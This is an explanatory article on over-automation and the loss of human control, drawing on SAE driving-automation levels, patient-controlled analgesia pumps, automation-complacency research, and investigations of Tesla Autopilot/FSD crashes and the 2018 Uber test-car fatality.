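# Over-automation and the loss of human control in self-driving cars and patient-controlled pain pumps

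## What people must do when a machine does most of the work

Over-automation, also called excessive automation, means giving a machine more of a job than its design, or the people who supervise it, can safely support. The problem arises wherever a person is nominally in charge of equipment that mostly runs by itself, such as aircraft, ships, power stations, cars that steer themselves and the pumps that hospitals use to relieve pain. The usual harm is that people lose control, which here means the ability to know what the machine is doing and to change it in time to affect the outcome. Leaving people too much control can also be dangerous, because people drive drunk and nurses type wrong numbers into pumps. A machine that blocks such actions can be safer than a person who is free to take them.

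A self-steering car steers continuously while a person sits at the wheel and watches. A pain pump, by contrast, mostly delivers doses when a patient presses a button, and the staff who programmed it have usually left the room.

### Who watches the road and who acts when the system fails

Most discussion of automated cars relies on the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which this association of transport engineers wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. The levels depend on how the car and the person share the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and responding to them, but not on who chooses the destination and route. They also depend on who acts when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for.

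| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Acts when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat |
| 4, high automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
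| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typical driver could cope | System | System |

For the person in the driver's seat, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may hold its lane for an hour without help, but by definition it can recognise and respond to only some events on the road. The driver must watch for the rest and be ready to take over all of the driving immediately.

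At Level 3 the driver may look away. When the car meets something it cannot handle, it issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the driver time to resume control, which is called the takeover. If nobody responds, some cars will stop in their lane. SAE International distinguishes the watching required at Level 2 from the "receptivity" required at Level 3, which it compares to hearing a fire alarm and reacting without having monitored it. The Level 3 driver must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request.

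A Level 4 car can drive itself, with no driver, within a set area or under set conditions. If something goes wrong, it must reach a safe stop without anyone's help. Remote staff may still provide information the car requests or suggest a path around an obstacle. This is called remote assistance, and the car does the driving throughout.

The manufacturer assigns a driving system's level according to what it intended the system to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally the person ready to take over. "Level 2" therefore describes what the driver should be doing, without indicating whether people can keep doing it. The levels aren't a ranking either, since a Level 4 shuttle on an enclosed track can be simpler to engineer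 than a Level 3 car in mixed traffic. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to any single scale on which more automation must mean less human control.

### What a pain pump delivers and who decides it

In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), a computerised pump gives a small preset dose of an opioid, often morphine, when the patient presses a handheld button. Hospitals use it mainly after surgery. *Time-dependent analysis of dosage delivery information for patient-controlled analgesia services* argues for PCA on the grounds that pain is hard to measure from outside and only the patient knows how bad it is.

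A handful of settings determine what the pump does. The most basic is the drug concentration. A pump pushes liquid, so its computer has to convert a dose in milligrams into a volume in millilitres:

volume = dose ÷ concentration

In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*, the syringes held 1 mg of morphine per millilitre and each dose was 1 mg, so each successful press delivered 1 ml. At twice the concentration, the same dose would take half the volume. The computer can deliver the correct dose only if someone has entered the right concentration.

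*Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes the other settings. The demand dose is the amount of drug delivered by each successful press. The lockout interval is the time after a dose when further presses have no effect, typically five to ten minutes. It lets one dose act before the next arrives, but too long an interval leaves the patient in pain. Another setting limits the total dose over a longer period, which is one hour in the UCSF guide and four hours on OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists.

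In an invented but plausible example, a pump has a demand dose of 1 mg, a lockout interval of ten minutes and a four-hour limit of 20 mg. A patient who presses the button at every opportunity gets 6 mg in the first hour and would get 24 mg in four hours without the limit. With it, the patient reaches 20 mg after a little more than three hours, and the button then does nothing for a while.

Clinicians can also set a background infusion, a steady flow that continues whether or not the patient presses the button. Opioids kill mainly through respiratory depression, which is dangerously slow or shallow breathing. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, a drowsy patient tends to stop pressing. A background infusion weakens this safeguard because it keeps running when the patient is already sedated or asleep, which is why OpenAnesthesia links it to more respiratory depression.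 The benefit looks small, at least for adults. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* reports that adults on a background infusion use more opioid without better pain relief.

Despite the name, a patient using a patient-controlled pump chooses only when to ask for a dose. A doctor, often an anaesthetist, prescribes the drug, the demand dose, the lockout interval, the limits and any background infusion. The pharmacy or manufacturer that fills the syringe sets the concentration. A nurse or another clinician then loads the syringe and enters the settings, which StatPearls, an online medical reference, describes as an ordinary part of preparing the pump. A key lock prevents anyone else from changing the programme. Some hospitals also require a second check. For example, the University of Toledo's *Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA)* requires a second nurse to verify the drug,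 the concentration and every setting when a patient arrives on transfer.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of what goes wrong when a machine does most of the work. The paper is about people who run automated industrial plants. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates every task he can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, regardless of whether people do those tasks well. The operator is left mostly with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

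Taking over from a machine requires practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner when he has to run it. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the situation may call for actions he has rarely or never taken.

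Operators' knowledge fades too. To diagnose a fault, an operator must understand how the process behaves, and people learn that by controlling it and seeing the results, for which a lecture is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have the chance to acquire those skills.

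Even an operator who has lost none of his skill needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on. The several seconds that a Level 3 car allows seem short by comparison, although a road is much easier to take in at a glance than a chemical plant.

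Watching for rare events is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, published by N. H. Mackworth in 1950, which tested how long people can stay alert for such events. Even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened in front of them. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log is of limited help, because people can copy figures without taking them in. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees nothing odd until the system can no longer compensate.

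The half-hour figure was not measured in cars and may not apply to them. Mackworth's finding concerns a source of information on which almost nothing changes, whereas a driver watches a moving scene. But in both cases, the event to be detected is rare. A Level 2 driver is waiting for a mistake by a system that has handled every bend so far, and each bend it handles makes the next check seem less necessary.

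Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already running the process by hand could do. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Automation can still help people control a system. Bainbridge reports experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Some of her own remedies call for more automation. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will work, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she recommends regular practice on the real controls or a simulator.

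The paper also notes that people who run a process by hand often see the effect of a slip within seconds and correct it. They make the same kinds of slip when setting up automatic equipment, but may get no such feedback. For example, a nurse who mistypes a number when setting up a pain pump may see a pump that appears to be running normally.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people respond to automation, and how organisations impose it, into four categories. *Use* is a person's choice to switch the automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence that choice, but individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict.

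*Misuse* is overreliance on automation, also called automation complacency. People trust a system beyond what it can do and so fail to check it. The term includes honest inattention. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), similarly uses "overreliance" to mean depending too much on a car's automation and failing to monitor it properly.

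*Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute most disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor checks a patient 1,000 times and real danger is present at one check. The monitor catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm at 5% of safe checks. It will produce about one true alarm and fifty false ones, so roughly 2% of its alarms are real. A nurse who learns to ignore that monitor is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a real alarm.

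Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people around it, whose job becomes whatever the automation leaves. This is the same leftover work that Bainbridge describes. Abuse overlaps with excessive automation, but a system can also be excessive because the technology cannot do the task, however carefully someone thought about its users.

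The distinction between misuse and abuse matters when assigning blame. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If they are right, investigators who find that a driver relied too heavily on a car still have to ask whether its design made that reliance likely. Such a design does not excuse the driver, who may have had ample warning.

### Three conditions of human control

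SAE International strongly discourages writers from saying that a driver "has control", because the phrase can refer to legal responsibility, physical handling or an engineering feedback loop. It advises anyone who must use the word "control" to qualify it carefully. The definition at the start of this section has three conditions, all of which must hold at the same time.

**The person must know the machine's state.** Some electric hobs have a flat glass top that looks the same hot or cold. A cook may have the switch within reach and plenty of time to use it, but if the indicator light has failed, she may put her hand on a hot plate.

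**The person must be able to change what the machine is doing.** Someone who sees a red sock among the white shirts a minute into a wash knows to take it out, but can't because the door is locked until the programme ends.

**The person has enough time and skill.** A motorist who has driven automatics for twenty years hires a car with a manual gearbox and stops on a steep hill. When the car starts to roll back, she notices at once, and the pedals she needs are under her feet. But she may not be able to work them in the right order before she touches the car behind. Time and skill are treated as one condition because each can partly make up for a lack of the other. With a longer gap behind her, a clumsier start would be good enough.

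In a Level 2 car, the driver has good means of control because the system, as SAE International describes it, disengages immediately when the driver wants it to. The weak points are knowledge and time, since the driver has to keep watching to know what is happening and may have only a second or two to act. In a Level 4 car, the means of control may be weaker by design because the system may delay a passenger's request to disengage, but nobody is relying on the passenger to prevent a crash.

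Several people share control of a pain pump. The patient can feel the pain and press the button, but cannot turn off a background infusion. The nurse has access to the settings and often has minutes to act, while a driver has seconds. But the nurse may not know that the programme contains an error, or how the patient is breathing at a given moment. The University of Toledo requires staff to record breathing and other signs when an infusion starts, thirty minutes later and at one hour. Between those checks, a patient's breathing can slow without anyone on the ward knowing, unless a monitor sounds an alarm.

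## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, 2016 to 2026

Tesla's two driver-assistance systems have drawn most of the public argument about overreliance in cars. Autopilot controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and steers to stay in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is more capable, and Tesla says it can manage most everyday driving. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

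### The Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on Autopilot along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off its roof. The driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone, died. He had not braked or steered. The weather was clear, and the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concluded that each driver could see far enough along the road to have prevented the crash.

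The car gave no warning and did not brake, and its records contain no sign that it detected the truck. Its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and could respond to an object it did not recognise as a vehicle only if the camera and radar both detected it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that can press carmakers to recall cars, tested the same model on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes of the same year responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. The driver was responsible for noticing a truck crossing the road, and NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without finding a defect.

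Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and during that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and sounded six chimes. The warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime, so he was presumably touching the wheel just long enough to prevent it. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the impact.

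Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force that the weight of a hand puts on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor measure, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road with his hands in his lap, so the 25 seconds are limited evidence of how long this driver was attentive. Investigators concluded from his failure to react to the truck that he was inattentive, but they could not establish why. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, although damage made the examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive.

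The warnings also came late. Above 45 mph, drivers could keep their hands off the wheel for between one and five minutes before the car displayed the first message. At 74 mph, a car travels about six miles in five minutes. At lower speeds, the car usually gave no warning. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

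The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps. The car had the map data to identify such roads, but it did not stop the driver from using Autopilot elsewhere. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the driver's misuse of automation stemmed partly from the designers' abuse of it.

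In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and added a temporary lockout for those who received three warnings. A year later, it responded to the NTSB's findings by saying that Autopilot had helped to reduce crashes. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) quotes the statement.

### Who wrote "because we can"

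Shneiderman attributes to the NTSB report a remark that the Williston crash shows what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can". The remark appears in the published report, in a concurring statement that board member Christopher Hart filed two days after the vote. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined the statement. The other two members did not, and the board did not adopt the remark as a finding.

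The board's findings concern what Autopilot allowed a driver to do. Hart also criticised how the industry was introducing such systems. He wrote that airlines, too, had automated early on because the technology existed, and had learned from experience that this did not necessarily make pilot and machine work better together. They then began to design for their combined performance. Hart thought Tesla had neglected the human side in several ways. Very few owners read the manual, and owners impressed by a car may experiment to see how far they can push it. He was also troubled that if a driver was unresponsive, the system's last resort was to stop in a live traffic lane.

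Hart thought driverless cars might eventually save tens of thousands of lives a year, and he noted that more than 90% of crashes are attributed to driver error.

### The investigation and the recall

In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing truck, in Delray Beach, Florida. This car also lost its roof, and its driver died. The NTSB again found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, and this time it directly faulted Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The board can only recommend changes. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the board's 2020 requests to federal agencies, including an evaluation of Autopilot for safety defects and a mandatory performance standard for driver monitoring.

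NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021. According to the technology site Digital Trends, it covered about 765,000 cars and began with 11 crashes into emergency vehicles stopped at scenes marked by lights, flares or cones. The agency later widened it to include driver behaviour, and eventually examined roughly 1,000 crashes. NHTSA concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

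On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. In the filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but it disagreed with the agency's analysis and described the recall as voluntary. Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, so no car had to go back to a garage.

The update made the visual warnings more prominent and made automatic steering simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on whether the driver was paying attention and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed them.

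In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. One reason was that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. The drivers who most need a safeguard are likely to go without it if it is optional.

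NHTSA also had evidence from its own laboratory and from the road, where it counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In five of them, the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Such a driver may believe the car is still steering when it is only holding its speed. Attention warnings do little to help, because the driver is mistaken about which functions are running.

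Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the remedy failed, because nobody can say whether crashes became rarer without knowing how far people drove on Autopilot before and after the update. The laboratory test compared the old and new software more directly. When testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. That result applies only to cars with a covered camera, but a driver who wants to avoid supervision can easily cover it. The Digital Trends chronology, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the query.

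### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury divided responsibility for a crash in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to retrieve his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American site Electrek.

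In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that defects led to the crash and that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200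 million to about $129 million. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict.

McGee was plainly careless, and the jury assigned Tesla less than half of the responsibility. The legal dispute is whether a driver's carelessness relieves the manufacturer of liability when the product made that carelessness more likely. The NTSB had treated the driver's carelessness and the car's design as joint causes of the Williston crash, but its investigations do not assign legal liability, and a jury's percentage does not measure how much the design contributed.

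### Whether the car notices that it cannot see

NHTSA's largest investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. Tesla once combined cameras with radar but later switched to cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust can blind the cameras, so the software has to detect when their view has deteriorated, which NHTSA calls degradation detection, and warn the driver.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The analysis is meant to assess whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

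A warning that always comes can still fail this test if it comes too late. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet a second, so an alert two seconds before an obstacle leaves roughly 200 feet in which to look up, understand the scene and brake. The driver can see fog, but he can't see how it has affected the camera's image, and in low sun his own view may be clearer than the camera's. Unless the system warns him, he has little reason to think it can no longer detect the road.

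By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it had linked nine incidents to the problem. One was fatal and two others caused injuries, and the agency was reviewing six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Tesla had updated the detection software in the meantime, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine.

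Press accounts differ on how much NHTSA has established. In the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, investigators still wrote of a "potential failure", while Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* states that the agency found that the system fails to warn drivers. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall but can end without one. Nine incidents justify the investigation but are too few to show how often the detection fails.

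### Fairfield and Katy

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Police had blocked four lanes with cones and flares while they dealt with an earlier fatal crash. The Tesla hit a parked patrol car at freeway speed and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that FSD was driving, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

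The dashcam footage shows the collision but not what was controlling the car. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and that the car's data logs could show whether it was. The driver's account is not obviously self-serving, since he admitted to sleeping at the wheel, but he had only just woken up in the crash and is a poor witness to what the car was doing a few seconds earlier.

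If he was right, two safeguards failed. FSD did not respond adequately to a closed road full of flashing lights, the same kind of scene that had prompted NHTSA's investigation five years before. The cabin camera, Tesla's main check on drivers since 2024, did not wake a sleeping driver. Tesla acknowledges in its manual that this monitoring does not work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

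In a similar crash in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, a driver who admitted to using his phone while in "self-driving mode" hit a parked police car after midnight, and the officer jumped clear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Again, the police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

A fatal crash in Texas gives good reason to wait for the data. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using an automated driving system. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) opened by describing the car as a Tesla "using an automated driving feature", but added that the technology's role was unclear.

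Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, gave a different account within days. *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. By his account, the car reached 73 mph and the driver kept his foot on the pedal even after the impact. Tesla had an obvious interest in this version, but federal investigators later confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

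The driver may not have been lying. He may have switched the system on, pressed the accelerator by mistake and still believed the car was driving itself. Either way, the pedal let him change what the car was doing, and the way he used it killed someone. If the car had blocked full acceleration towards a house, he would have had less control, but she might have survived.

### What the names promise

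Hart had objected to the word "Autopilot" in 2017. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is flying, but the public may conclude from the name that the driver does not need to pay attention. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests even more automation. After Fairfield, the California Highway Patrol explained in a statement carried by Police1's *Dashcam* that "despite its name" the system is not fully autonomous.

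Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". In the United States, Tesla has kept the old name but added "(Supervised)". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has not always supported that qualification. In December 2025, according to Digital Trends, he said that drivers could text with the system on, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state.

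It is hard to say how much a name contributes to a crash. A hundred trouble-free commutes give an owner more reason to trust the car than any brochure does, and that owner would probably grow complacent under a duller name too. The name probably matters most to new owners, who have no experience with the car. Tesla would lose some marketing value by changing it, but the car would drive the same way, so a new name is one of the cheaper remedies even if the benefit is small.

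### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla argues that supervised automation saves lives, and claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) quotes and disputes that figure in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The reasoning behind the claim is respectable, since software does not get drunk or fall asleep, and an attentive driver can catch many of its errors while it catches some of the driver's. If the true benefit were even a fraction of what Tesla claims, people would die because they were frightened into not using the system, which Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse.

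The comparison depends partly on where people use the system. Suppose, with invented crash rates, that all cars have one major collision per million miles on highways and three on city streets, whether or not a computer is steering. According to Motorhead, Tesla's October 2026 safety report puts 42% of FSD miles off the highway. The system's overall rate would then be:

0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 3 = 1.84 collisions per million miles

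If other drivers did 70% of their miles in cities, their rate would be:

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 3 = 2.40 collisions per million miles

FSD would look 23% safer even if it prevented no crashes. But on these figures, the mix of roads could produce at most a threefold gap, and only if FSD drove entirely on highways and everyone else drove entirely in cities. The ninefold gap Tesla claims therefore requires either a real benefit or some other difference between the groups.

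The blog Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which a Tesla's airbags deployed while it was using driver assistance rose by 186% off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. These counts would rise with use even if the software had not changed. City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles over roughly the same period, so city crashes would be expected to rise faster. The blog says that crashes grew faster than miles driven. If so, the crash rate rose, but a shift towards harder roads could account for some of the increase.

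A second difficulty is deciding which collisions to count. Airbag deployment is a convenient threshold because the car records it automatically, but it isn't the same as severity. At Williston, the airbags did not deploy when the car went under the trailer, the impact that killed the driver. They deployed more than eight seconds later, when the car hit a utility pole. If the car had rolled to a stop in a field instead, a count based on airbags could have left out one of the best-known deaths involving driver assistance. A ratio also means little if the company counts only serious crashes for its own cars but includes minor ones for everyone else.

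Analysts also have to decide whether the system was driving. If a driver grabs the wheel a second before a collision that FSD was about to cause, analysts who count only crashes with the system on at impact will attribute the crash to the driver. They would make the opposite error if they attributed the Katy crash to FSD based on the driver's statement. According to Electrek, NHTSA has also raised the possibility that Tesla under-reports crashes in poor visibility.

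The drivers differ as well. Comparing people in recent Teslas with the whole population is unfair, because the population includes teenagers in fifteen-year-old cars without automatic emergency braking. A better comparison would use the same owners, in the same models and on similar roads, with FSD on and off. Even then, owners choose when to use FSD, which could bias the results. Many will take over in snow or at a confusing junction, which makes the system look safer than it is. Others may switch it on because they are tired, and that would make it look less safe.

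The corrected figure, whatever it is, will measure the safety of the car and its supervising driver together. It will be lower because alert drivers prevented some collisions, so it can't show that the car would be safe with nobody watching, which Tesla has to demonstrate for its driverless taxis. A good average wouldn't settle the argument over driver monitoring either, because FSD could prevent more crashes than it causes and still cause some that a better check on sleeping drivers would have stopped.

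Outsiders can't make most of these corrections without detailed mileage data. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report, in a standard format, crashes, incidents and miles driven with such systems switched on. Mileage broken down by road type, with matching figures for the same cars driven manually, would let outsiders check the ninefold claim.

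## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Unlike the drivers in the Tesla crashes, who were private owners, the operators of Uber's self-driving test cars were trained and paid to supervise them. Uber forbade them to use their phones at the wheel and filmed them as they worked. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old operator in the driver's seat, was unhurt. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) describes the crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car, although the car was not ready to drive without a human supervisor.

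The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and its own driving software. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4 on routes it had mapped in advance. During testing, the operator had to watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver must.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data.

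| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and the car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
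| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room to steer around her; car withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

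Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based each prediction on an object's past positions and on a "goal", meaning where that kind of object usually heads. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either. The software could still infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

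Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded her previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or about to move along a lane. Her recorded positions, taken together, would have shown her heading into the car's path.

### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The car sounded no alert when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert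 and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The company's reason was the risk of false alarms. If a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind may run into it. Since September 2016, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but they show why Uber might worry about sudden braking.

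Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to save Herzberg if the other limits had stayed in place. The time needed to build up to the maximum permitted braking was:

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

With 1.2 seconds remaining, a car that immediately began braking within those limits would, by a rough calculation, still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Police tests found that the Volvo could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which was more than the software allowed.

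### How the operator became the last safeguard

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians, so that result may be optimistic. However, Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a closed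 course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber also removed the second operator from its test cars. That person had sat in the front passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which it said let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second operator could have spotted Herzberg, and Vasquez might have been less likely to watch her phone with a colleague beside her. An operator working alone also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

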